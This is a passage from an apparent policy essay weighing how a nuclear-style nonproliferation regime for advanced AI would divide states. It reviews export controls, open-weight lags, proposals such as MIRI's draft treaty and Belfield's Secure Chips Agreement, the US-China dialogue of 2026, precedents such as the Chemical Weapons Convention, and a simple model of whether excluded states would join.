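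The objection about inputs is the most relevant to whether a dividing line would be permanent. The nearest thing in AI to enriched uranium or plutonium is the advanced chip. A few companies dominate its supply, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that this will not last, because export controls give everyone else a strong incentive to find substitutes. They think controls provide limited time before competitors catch up, and that the main policy question is how to use it.

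The contrast with nuclear materials is a matter of degree. Nuclear export controls also leaked, and five states besides the recognised five built weapons, though South Africa later gave its own up. But enriching uranium is still hard eight decades after the first bomb, while making today's best chips probably won't be hard eight decades from now. Ansari also sees a problem of timing, because a treaty might need chips that record how much computing they have done. He cites estimates that developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years. He thinks the concentration of chipmaking that would let governments impose them may last about as long, so it might be over by the time a permanent line could be enforced.

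Horowitz and Kahn describe the value of a nuclear weapon as binary, because even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like engines or electricity, where the benefit depends on how good a state's technology is. It seems to follow that exclusion from AI would matter less, because no single moment separates the states that have it from those that don't.

Over a longer period the same fact can work against the excluded state. North Korea needed only a few working bombs, not an arsenal to match America's, to get most of what it wanted from them. A state that reaches the 2026 AI frontier in 2029 has gained something useful, but it is still three years behind. Klyman and Piliero list this as a difference between the two technologies, since AI's advantages do not plateau. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception to their own argument for superintelligence, which might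 give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage if anyone builds it. They call the concept ambiguous and unproven, but such an advantage could suddenly make the gap permanent.

### Learning from a poor fit

The peace researcher Sophia Hatz thinks the nuclear precedent is useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that most of what they get from it does not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals respectable to discuss, and provides warnings. It is also useful to identify differences between the technologies that would make a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons fail for AI.

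One of her warnings is against drawing a line too early. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. One of the studies in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread. By that reasoning, a leader in AI would most want to freeze the ranking when its main rival is least likely to agree.

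Hatz defends the comparison as an aid to thought, and Horowitz and Kahn attack it as a template for institutions, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatz's evidence leans towards people who find the comparison useful, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, but her argument does not depend on how many people find it useful. The question of permanence is harder for AI because its value may keep rising, while the value of nuclear weapons levels off. This difference is easiest to see when the two are compared.

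### What a frozen level would mean

The time horizon, a measure explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the difference into numbers. Testers estimate how long each task in a set takes a human expert, then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on the newest tasks. If an agreement held one state at that level while the leaders continued at that pace, the frontier would move ahead by a factor of about 10 in one year (12 ÷ 3.6, or three and a third, doublings) and about 100 in two. After two years, the frontier models would manage about 2,700 hours of work,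 which is well over a year for one person, while the excluded state's models would still manage 27 hours.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR used to estimate it at seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026 that predicted the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026), Mozilla fitted a line to METR's data and got 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

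| Doubling time | Frontier's lead after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's fit for closed models) | 4.5 times | 21 times |
| 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 3.3 times | 11 times |

None of these factors measures national power. A country whose AI models had a time horizon a hundred times shorter would not be a hundred times poorer or weaker. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can check, and models do worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

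Work inside companies also seems to be harder for models than the tests are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's figures are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that this discrepancy is growing, which would make the tenfold yearly lead too large as well. If the tests always overstated ability by the same factor, the ratio between two states' horizons would be unaffected.

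Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better, because a small rise in score may mean a huge gain in usefulness or hardly any. A state's power also depends on much that no model supplies, including its population, factories and armed forces. France, for example, would still have nuclear weapons if its AI made no progress for two years. Power depends too on how many copies of a model a state's data centres can run.

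A nuclear bomb built in 1967 would still deter an attack in 2026, but a state that stopped at 2026-level AI would fall further behind each year that progress continued, even at the slowest rate estimated in the table.

### What wears a line away

Every state outside an agreement would keep developing its AI capabilities, and many inside one would be tempted to do the same. Four things help states that are behind to catch up.

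**More efficient training.** Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a state with a fixed supply of chips can still build better models each year. This weakens a dividing line based on limits on compute. The gap closes only partly, because the leaders can use the same methods on far more chips.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, requires only enough access to collect those answers, not smuggled chips or stolen weights. A company that sells its best model around the world therefore helps its competitors copy it, which it could avoid by keeping the model private.

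Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Ansari points out that this is hard to stop because export controls provide no technical way to check where a chip goes after its sale, or to detect that a buyer in a third country has passed it on. Yet chips are still the easiest part of AI to police. Abhivardhan and Panda (2026), in *Chips, Code, and Control*, contrast them with code, data, talent and models, which don't pass through ports and factories. Smugglers can probably supply a useful number of chips, but a frontier data centre needs a great many, along with a power supply that is difficult to hide.

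Open-weight models do the most for countries that train no large models themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each model's weights became public a publicly available closed model had first scored as well on the same index. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

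These lags are uncertain. Developers may have had stronger private models for months before releasing them, which would make the true delay longer. The lag also varies with the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer delay in cyber, the field that worried the American government in June. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring several years of progress on one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its own period. But it also judges that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

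At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a delay of 93 days puts the follower behind by a factor of about 1.8, and Ergo's 177 days on 3 December put it behind by a factor of about three. These figures are rough because they combine two different measures. More importantly, the factor stays the same as long as the delay does. A state that can always download the best model from a few months earlier stays a few months behind, while a state held at a fixed level falls another year behind every year.

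Open models might even catch up with closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found in September that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for frontier models is slightly shorter than Mozilla's figure for open models, so the two groups may well be improving at similar rates.

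A dividing line can be permanent even if it is only a fixed delay in access to new models. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* observes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had had the most capable model for two months before anyone else, and predicts similar delays for later models. In such a system, each model soon reaches every state, but some states always get the newest one late. The delay hardly matters to a company that wants help with its accounts, but two months may be too long for a hospital defending its network.

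### The frontier premium

Which forces prove stronger depends on circumstances that nobody can yet predict. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment reduce these to two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Together, the variables give four possible worlds. They call the one with fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". The table below places the other three where their names suggest they belong, and its last column applies the scheme to a dividing line.

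| Progress | Premium | Scenario | What happens to a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Leaders can enforce it, and the gap grows |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Leaders can enforce it, but the gap grows slowly |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | It leaks, and states that obey it fall behind those that don't |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | It loses most of its effect |

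In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of compute produce large gains, developers find ways to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, partly by enforcing export controls. The US government would then have the means and the motive to restrict access, and Winter-Levy expects the world to divide into haves and have-nots. Of the four forces that could erode this divide, only cheaper training would still have much effect, and it would come too late to help.

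If leading in AI remains a large advantage but progress slows, a legal line matters more in keeping followers behind. They have time to learn the leaders' methods, so a government that wants to preserve its lead has to keep deliberately withholding chips and models. An excluded state could reasonably blame the rule for its position, which is harder when it would have fallen behind anyway.

A treaty fits poorly with fast progress and a small premium on having the best AI systems. Good copies appear within months, so states that ignore the treaty's dividing line can keep up fairly well, and the burden falls on those that obey it. When progress is slow and the premium is small, almost every country can get systems close to the best, and its success depends on how well its firms and public services use them.

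At the end of 2026 the world looks closest to the fast, small-premium case, at least by published scores, but that could change quickly. Winter-Levy notes that the two variables are linked, because scaling up compute may bring both rapid progress and an advantage for the leading country. With a doubling time of seven months, a follower three months behind trails by a factor of about 1.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months the factor is 1.8, and with one month it would be eight. If progress accelerated, a lag that is tolerable now could therefore become a large premium, even if open-weight developers fell no further behind.

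### When an AI line would be heavier than the nuclear one

Germany and Japan became two of the richest countries in the world without nuclear weapons. The NPT allowed them reactors, an ally's weapons protected them, and the advantage of having nuclear weapons did not double every few months. A dividing line in AI would hurt excluded states more if four conditions held together. The line would have to cap what they may build while the privileged states kept advancing; a cap that also bound the privileged states, as some draft agreements propose, would stop the gap from growing. Progress would have to carry over from software into medicine, industry and war. Developers would have to stop publishing capable weights and prevent distillation. And the excluded states would have to lack dependable access to the leaders' models, since a country that can rent the best model loses much less by being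 unable to build it. The cut-off of June 2026 showed how quickly that access can end.

The line would disappear if these conditions failed. Progress at the frontier could slow, allowing followers to catch up as training became cheaper, or advanced chipmaking could spread to countries that refused to enforce the rule. Even if the technology kept advancing at the same pace, at least one capable developer could keep publishing its models within a few months of the frontier, which would give excluded states nearly everything the rule was meant to deny them. However, if the agreement named its privileged members and gave each a veto, the excluded states would still be in the lower class on paper, as India is under the NPT.

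## Proposed AI agreements and whom each would restrict

An AI agreement could follow the NPT and restrict all but the leading states, set one limit for everyone, or move the most dangerous work from national governments to an international body. Researchers have outlined all three designs, but no government has adopted any of them. Most would need the consent of the United States and China, which have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents.

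### Designs that leave the leaders free

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes different ways to restrain the leading powers and dangerous outsiders. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI.) They expect threats, rather than a treaty, to hold back the United States and China. If either country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the other, its rival would sabotage the project. The rival might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

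The proposed nonproliferation measures target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft.

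Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this strategy to the NPT, which they describe as having united the powers to keep bomb material from terrorists. That description omits the treaty's main burden, which fell on ordinary states such as Sweden and Japan that had to renounce the bomb. The NPT sorts states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, whereas this strategy would keep decisions in the hands of "more responsible states". The governments that export chips would decide which states count as responsible, and Gusterson complained that the nuclear powers made such judgments in their own favour.

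Almost every government wants to keep advanced AI from terrorists, and a rule that denies it only to them and a few pariah states still has the advantage of excluding far fewer states than the NPT does. But the licences would apply to every foreign buyer, so a country such as Brazil would belong to neither class yet need an exporter's approval.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to sort states by whether they comply with safeguards on training frontier models. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check that states apply them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that produce the most advanced AI chips would refuse to export large quantities to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which forbids nuclear exports without safeguards. The agreement would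 cover roughly one chip in 400,000 and would need active help from only a few producers, namely the United States and some of its allies. A state could not avoid the restrictions by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years.

A state on the restricted side of this line could cross it by changing its conduct, which India cannot do under the NPT. The leading states would also have duties. Their developers might have to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and submit to outside tests. But no rule would cap what they build, and the penalty for breaking the safeguards, losing access to chips, would be weakest against the leading states. The United States designs those chips, so only its partners could punish it, for instance if the Netherlands stopped selling it chipmaking machines.

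Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, without China. One bloc would then decide whether the other complied. He also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which ranked partner countries in three tiers that reflected their financial contributions, the technology they received and their place in the queue. If governments adopted both ideas, they would create at least three classes of state: members of the project, other compliant states that could buy chips, and the rest.

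He concedes that critics may call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT, and expects that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips around the world, and that under his agreement a state would at least know how to get the restriction lifted. That is a good argument against the controls as they stood in 2024, but it does little to justify the privileges of the upper class of states.

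The closest copy of the nuclear original is "NPT+", which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, analyse as one of several options. A club of major powers would compete in advanced AI within limits and keep everyone else out. It would have three parts:

- controls to stop the technology from spreading beyond the club
- norms of use among the members, who might disclose their military doctrines to each other without revealing what their systems can do
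- compensation for the excluded states, which could include access to the members' AI over the internet

Emery-Xu and his co-authors think this would be the easiest kind of international agreement to create. Powerful states tend to support rules that protect their position, and tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring what happens inside a country. Cheating also matters less when the cheater is weak, since the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

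They acknowledge that there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system" if only some nations may have the technology. They also expect the rules to erode, because excluded states would protest unless the club paid them enough, and companies inside the club would want to sell to them. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict system of export controls against the Soviet bloc, with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

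Access to AI models is less secure compensation than a reactor built under Article IV of the NPT. A model's owner can end a foreign customer's access in an evening, as happened in June 2026, while a reactor stays in place if relations worsen.

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that a club would be enough if its members kept having reasons to take dangerous risks. With nuclear weapons, those reasons faded once each superpower could survive a first strike and hit back. One more warhead then added little, and they could agree to limits. If each advance in AI remains worth a dangerous risk, a club would reduce how many take that risk but would not stop its members from taking it.

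### The American-Chinese dialogue of 2026

The United States and China, the two most likely members of such a club, opened a new series of talks on AI in September 2026. Their governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held the first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Before that week's summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

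President Xi Jinping's state visit ended on 25 September with two results on AI: a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the first the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text calls it the AI dialogue. The two official statements otherwise differ little (both are printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation on AI*, 2026).

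In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said the US and Chinese governments should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, and would compare how they test advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government promised to slow its AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

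Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, as of 17 November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A week later, with the next round of talks still due that month, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

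So far the dialogue restricts nobody, at home or abroad. It is much more like a Cold War hotline than the NPT. Other governments may still want to watch it closely, because they are not part of it and because the definition that put most of them in the NPT's lower class came from a draft that two superpowers had agreed on between themselves.

### One ceiling for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that would restrict the leaders most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases the limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

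| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

A lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply to further training of existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into methods that let developers do more with the same computing power.

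These limits are far below the level of frontier models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum, and training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the maximum by Belfield's figure. American and Chinese AI companies would have to stop their main work, while most countries would give up nothing they were doing. The NPT, by contrast, let the states it recognized as nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them.

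The ceiling would not affect all states equally, however, because the draft lets people go on using existing AI. A state whose companies had trained powerful models before the agreement could keep running them, while latecomers could not lawfully train equally powerful ones. This would work rather like the NPT's cut-off date, with the large difference that the leaders could not keep advancing, so the gap would stop growing. States without a powerful model of their own might also rent one or download an open-weight model.

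The draft's treatment of the United States and China is openly unequal. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles gives them these powers:

- **Government.** They are the first members of an Executive Council, and perhaps the only ones there will ever be. It decides by unanimous consent, so each has a veto.
- **Inspection.** A technical body inspects everyone, but any training run in the monitored range, in any member state, also needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on the spot. The two also run their own intelligence operations to check compliance.
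- **Changes.** The technical body can adjust the limits, subject to the council's veto. Only the council can approve an amendment, though all members attend a review conference every three years.
- **Enforcement.** Members may use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews whether an attack was justified.

A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, compared with three under the NPT, and must help the remaining members make sure that it cannot build superintelligence afterwards. In return for joining, other countries might get security and access to computing for permitted uses. Those that refused might face sanctions.

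Scher and colleagues defend the council as a reflection of who matters in AI, and argue that an agreement is easier to update when few states have to consent. The second argument has some force, because limits on computing go out of date quickly and an amendment procedure like the NPT's would be far too slow. But it justifies keeping the council small, not keeping the same two members forever. They do expect that other powerful states may join.

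The ceiling does not depend on this arrangement. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany a book by two of MIRI's leaders, sets the same limits on training but is governed differently. All members meet at least once a year, with one vote each. They elect ten of the council's fifteen members, and the other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Those five are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, but here they have no veto, and the ten elected members could outvote them on anything. States that refused to join would form the excluded class and could not own large numbers of AI chips.

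The Indian analyst Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group think tank, wants a far higher ceiling. His *India's AI Gambit* calls the plan an "inverse" NPT because it creates no privileged states. Nobody could use more than 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train a model. The limit would initially last ten years, with reviews every five, and experts would audit compliance, although he does not specify who would appoint them. He also proposes a limit of 10<sup>21</sup> on running models, but does not say whether it applies to one answer, one user or one data centre.

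Waslekar's limit is 10,000 times as high as MIRI's and, by his own estimate, 100,000 times what India's language models use now. He chose it so that India and other developing countries could catch up without hitting it. Belfield put the largest training runs at about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in September 2024. If they kept doubling every six months, the rate Ansari estimates, the leaders would reach Waslekar's limit in early 2028. At the same rate, a country starting where he places India would need a little over eight years, and the first ten-year term would be nearly over by then.

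This ceiling would restrict nobody at first, and later only the leaders. It is a much weaker safety measure than MIRI's because it would allow several more years of growth at the frontier and does not limit research, so developers could keep improving their models after reaching the cap. Waslekar's main aim is to include the countries that are behind, and he would add a shared international research laboratory and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. He presents these as things developing countries should have anyway, not as compensation for giving something up.

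The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resembles an early step on MIRI's suggested path to a treaty. The two governments have not announced any of the later steps, which include advance notice of major training runs, joint tests of inspection methods and, eventually, binding limits.

### Ownership by an international body

Governments could also agree that no state, however advanced, should do the most dangerous AI work. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspections alone could never keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote its unanimous finding that a system that relied on policing offered "no prospect of security". The committee proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Any national plant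 of this kind would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only in stages, once the system of control was working.

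The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps, because it would have had to open its territory and hand over its nuclear industry while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, then arrange controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto, since most UN members sided with Washington. It had a secret reason to object as well, since its own bomb project was well under way. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

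Each side's offer was hard for the other to accept. Gromyko asked the Americans to give up their weapons before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The Baruch Plan would have ended in equality, with no state owning a bomb, but only after a period of inequality whose length the United States could influence. The non-nuclear states that joined the NPT accepted a similar promise in Article VI, and the nuclear states still have not disarmed.

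An international AI project would have the same timing problem, and perhaps a worse one. Countries that were behind would have to close or limit their own projects when they joined. The leader would have to hand over its best models. Because a model is a set of files, nobody could be sure that the leader had not kept a copy, whereas the United States could have dismantled its bombs in front of witnesses.

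Emery-Xu and colleagues nonetheless think an international monopoly is worth reconsidering, because it would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits, though it might reduce national sovereignty. Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have shown little interest in a version modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Waslekar's laboratory would restrict states less, since they could join it and still train their own models.

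The designs compare as follows on the points that matter most to an excluded state.

| Design | Does it bind those ahead? | Who inspects whom | Who can change the rules | What other states get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Strategy | Only by threat of sabotage | Exporters check buyers; the leading powers spy on each other | Exporting governments | Licensed chips, if trusted |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Safeguards, but no ceiling | An international agency checks members | Left open | Chips, if compliant |
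| NPT+ | Norms of use only | Mainly the club checks outsiders | Left open | Access to the club's AI |
| MIRI's draft | Yes, most heavily | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China, each with a veto | Security and permitted computing |
| Waslekar's cap | Yes, from about 2028 | Unnamed auditors | Left open, with reviews every five years | A shared laboratory and training centres |
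| Baruch Plan (1946) | Yes, but last | An international authority checks everyone | A treaty among governments | A share in peaceful nuclear energy |

### Two treaties without a permanent upper class

Governments have twice dealt with a dangerous technology that some states had and others lacked without leaving the first group privileged for good.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its parties. The treaty distinguishes states that owned such weapons from states that did not, but it puts the extra duties on the owners. They had to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection within ten years, or fifteen with an extension. Eight countries declared weapons, including the United States, Russia and India. Several missed their deadlines, and the United States did not finish until July 2023, eleven years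 late, though inspectors observed the destruction. Chemical plants in every member state are open to inspection, and any party, not just a special class of them, can block an amendment by voting against it.

The convention has failures too. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have never become parties.

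The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy it. It sets different duties for two classes of states. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Since 1991, richer countries have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs, and each group has seven seats on the committee that runs it. The parties can tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote if a majority of each group agrees. Every country has joined.

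The Montreal Protocol is an unequal treaty that few people resent. Its stricter duties fell first on the states that had caused most of the damage, the difference between the two classes had an end date, and a fund paid the weaker group from early on. The NPT has none of these features. An AI agreement could borrow them. For example, it could lower the leading states' training limits first and set a date after which the same limit applied to all, or it could pay for other countries' access to approved models from a fund that those countries helped to run.

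The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol restricted things that were easier to give up than advanced AI would be. By the 1990s the major armies had little use for chemical weapons, and manufacturers were already developing substitutes for CFCs in the protocol's early years. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about the ban on biological weapons, which the nuclear powers could accept because they had more effective weapons. No substitute for advanced AI is in sight, unless developers can build systems that are safe and nearly as useful.

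### The case against any arms control for AI

Some critics think that any limit on AI would be a mistake, whether equal or unequal. A leading state that accepts a limit gives up an advantage as soon as it signs and gets only a promise in return. If its rival cheats, the limit restrains only the state that complies. Cheating would be easier than with missiles, because software is simple to copy and hide. Inspection can also do harm, because a cyber weapon depends on secrecy and loses much of its value once its owner declares it to an inspector.

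This argument has considerable historical support. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed the arms control treaties signed since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and violated it on a large scale. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when the technology barely worked, and left the treaty when the technology seemed more promising. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour export controls and deterrence, also expect a voluntary halt to fail because each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

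Cheating is most dangerous when the lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries signed a halt and China secretly ignored it for a year, China would be ahead.

The objection is strong against MIRI's ceiling, which would restrict the leading states most, and fairly weak against an incident hotline or an effort to keep chips from terrorists, which would require them to give up very little. It also concerns the interests of the leading states. A country such as India or Canada would still face a hierarchy without an agreement, because Washington can rewrite the export rules it lives under on its own.

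MIRI answers that inspectors can count chips even if they cannot count software, and that frontier training needs too many chips to hide easily. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would be unacceptable. Losing a six-month lead will matter little to someone who shares that estimate, but someone who thinks the danger is remote will see a ceiling as a large sacrifice for very little, even with better inspectors.

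## Whether excluded states would join and obey an unequal AI regime

Most of the governments restricted by an AI agreement would not have helped draft it, but each would have to decide whether to sign and, later, whether to keep obeying. A simple calculation can represent that choice. It leaves out much, including pride, alliances and any belief that states ought to obey rules, but it helps show what would have to change before a government changed its mind.

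### The decision to join

Suppose the leading states ask a country to give up building frontier models. In return they promise benefits such as access to their own models and help with computing. Five quantities matter:

- B is what the promised benefits would be worth if the leaders delivered all of them.
- t is trust, the government's own estimate of the probability that the leaders will deliver.
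- V is the value of an independent capability, meaning frontier models that the country controls itself.
- q is the chance of getting that capability by staying out.
- C is the penalty the government expects for staying out, such as lost trade or lost access to chips.

Joining is worth B × t, and staying out is worth V × q − C. The government joins if joining is worth at least as much as staying out, so the minimum trust, t, it needs is (V × q − C) ÷ B.

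As an illustration, if B = 30, V = 100, q = 0.3 and C = 15, staying out is worth 100 × 0.3 − 15 = 15 and joining is worth 30 × t, so the state joins only if t is at least 0.5. Nobody has measured the real values for any state. In this example, the promised benefits are worth less than a third of an independent capability, but the bargain can still work because the state would probably fail to develop one on its own and would face a penalty for trying.

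Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Benefits (B) rise from 30 to 45 | 0.33 |
| Chance of success alone (q) rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Chance of success alone rises to 0.5 | More than 1, so even a certain promise is too small |
| Expected penalty (C) falls from 15 to 5 | 0.83 |
| Expected penalty rises to 30 | 0, so the state joins even if it expects nothing |

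The calculation omits the benefit many NPT members valued most, the safety they gain from other countries' restraint, which may be worth more than everything else in the bargain. But if the regime would continue without a particular state, that state gets the same safety whether or not it signs, so the safety doesn't affect whether joining is better for it than staying out.

The value of others' restraint stops cancelling out if one state's refusal could unravel the regime. Suppose that restraint is worth 40 to the state, and there is a one in four chance that its refusal would lead everyone else to give up. Joining then protects a further 10 in expected value, and the trust the state needs in order to join falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Nuclear refusals could easily have this effect between neighbours. For example, Argentina would be very unlikely to have stayed without a bomb if Brazil had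 built one. In AI, a refusal by South Korea might have the same effect, since its companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, but a refusal by Iceland would not.

### What a broken promise costs the next treaty

A government's trust in a new promise presumably depends on how well the same powers kept their earlier ones. In the example, a government with t at 0.6 joins for benefits worth 25. If those powers then break a promise in another treaty and the government's trust falls to 0.4, it wants benefits worth 37.5, or 50% more, for the same restraint.

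The leaders could also get excluded states to join and obey by making stronger threats. With benefits fixed at 30 and trust at 0.4, raising the expected penalty from 15 to 18 is enough. Leaders that have lost others' trust may therefore find threats easier to use than promises.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only supports an inference that the NPT's record would lead excluded states to demand more before joining an AI treaty. Nobody seems to have measured whether governments carry distrust from one treaty to another. The closest evidence is Brazil's refusal to accept further nuclear restrictions until the five nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament, but that refusal concerns the NPT itself and has other motives too.

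Some states' behaviour suggests the opposite. South Africa and Ireland have complained about Article VI for decades, yet the leaders of both signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published that September. The signatories want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Signing a call imposes no obligations, so this evidence is also weak. Officials who work on AI may judge the United States more by the cut-off of June 2026 than by its 1968 promise to pursue nuclear disarmament.

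The NPT's record matters more if the drafters of an AI regime openly copy the treaty. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, proposed a "grand bargain" for AI that would pair limits on computing and exports with transparency and a plan for sharing the benefits. A government that thinks the nuclear powers broke the original bargain could reasonably ask why an AI bargain would go better.

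### How AI changes the terms

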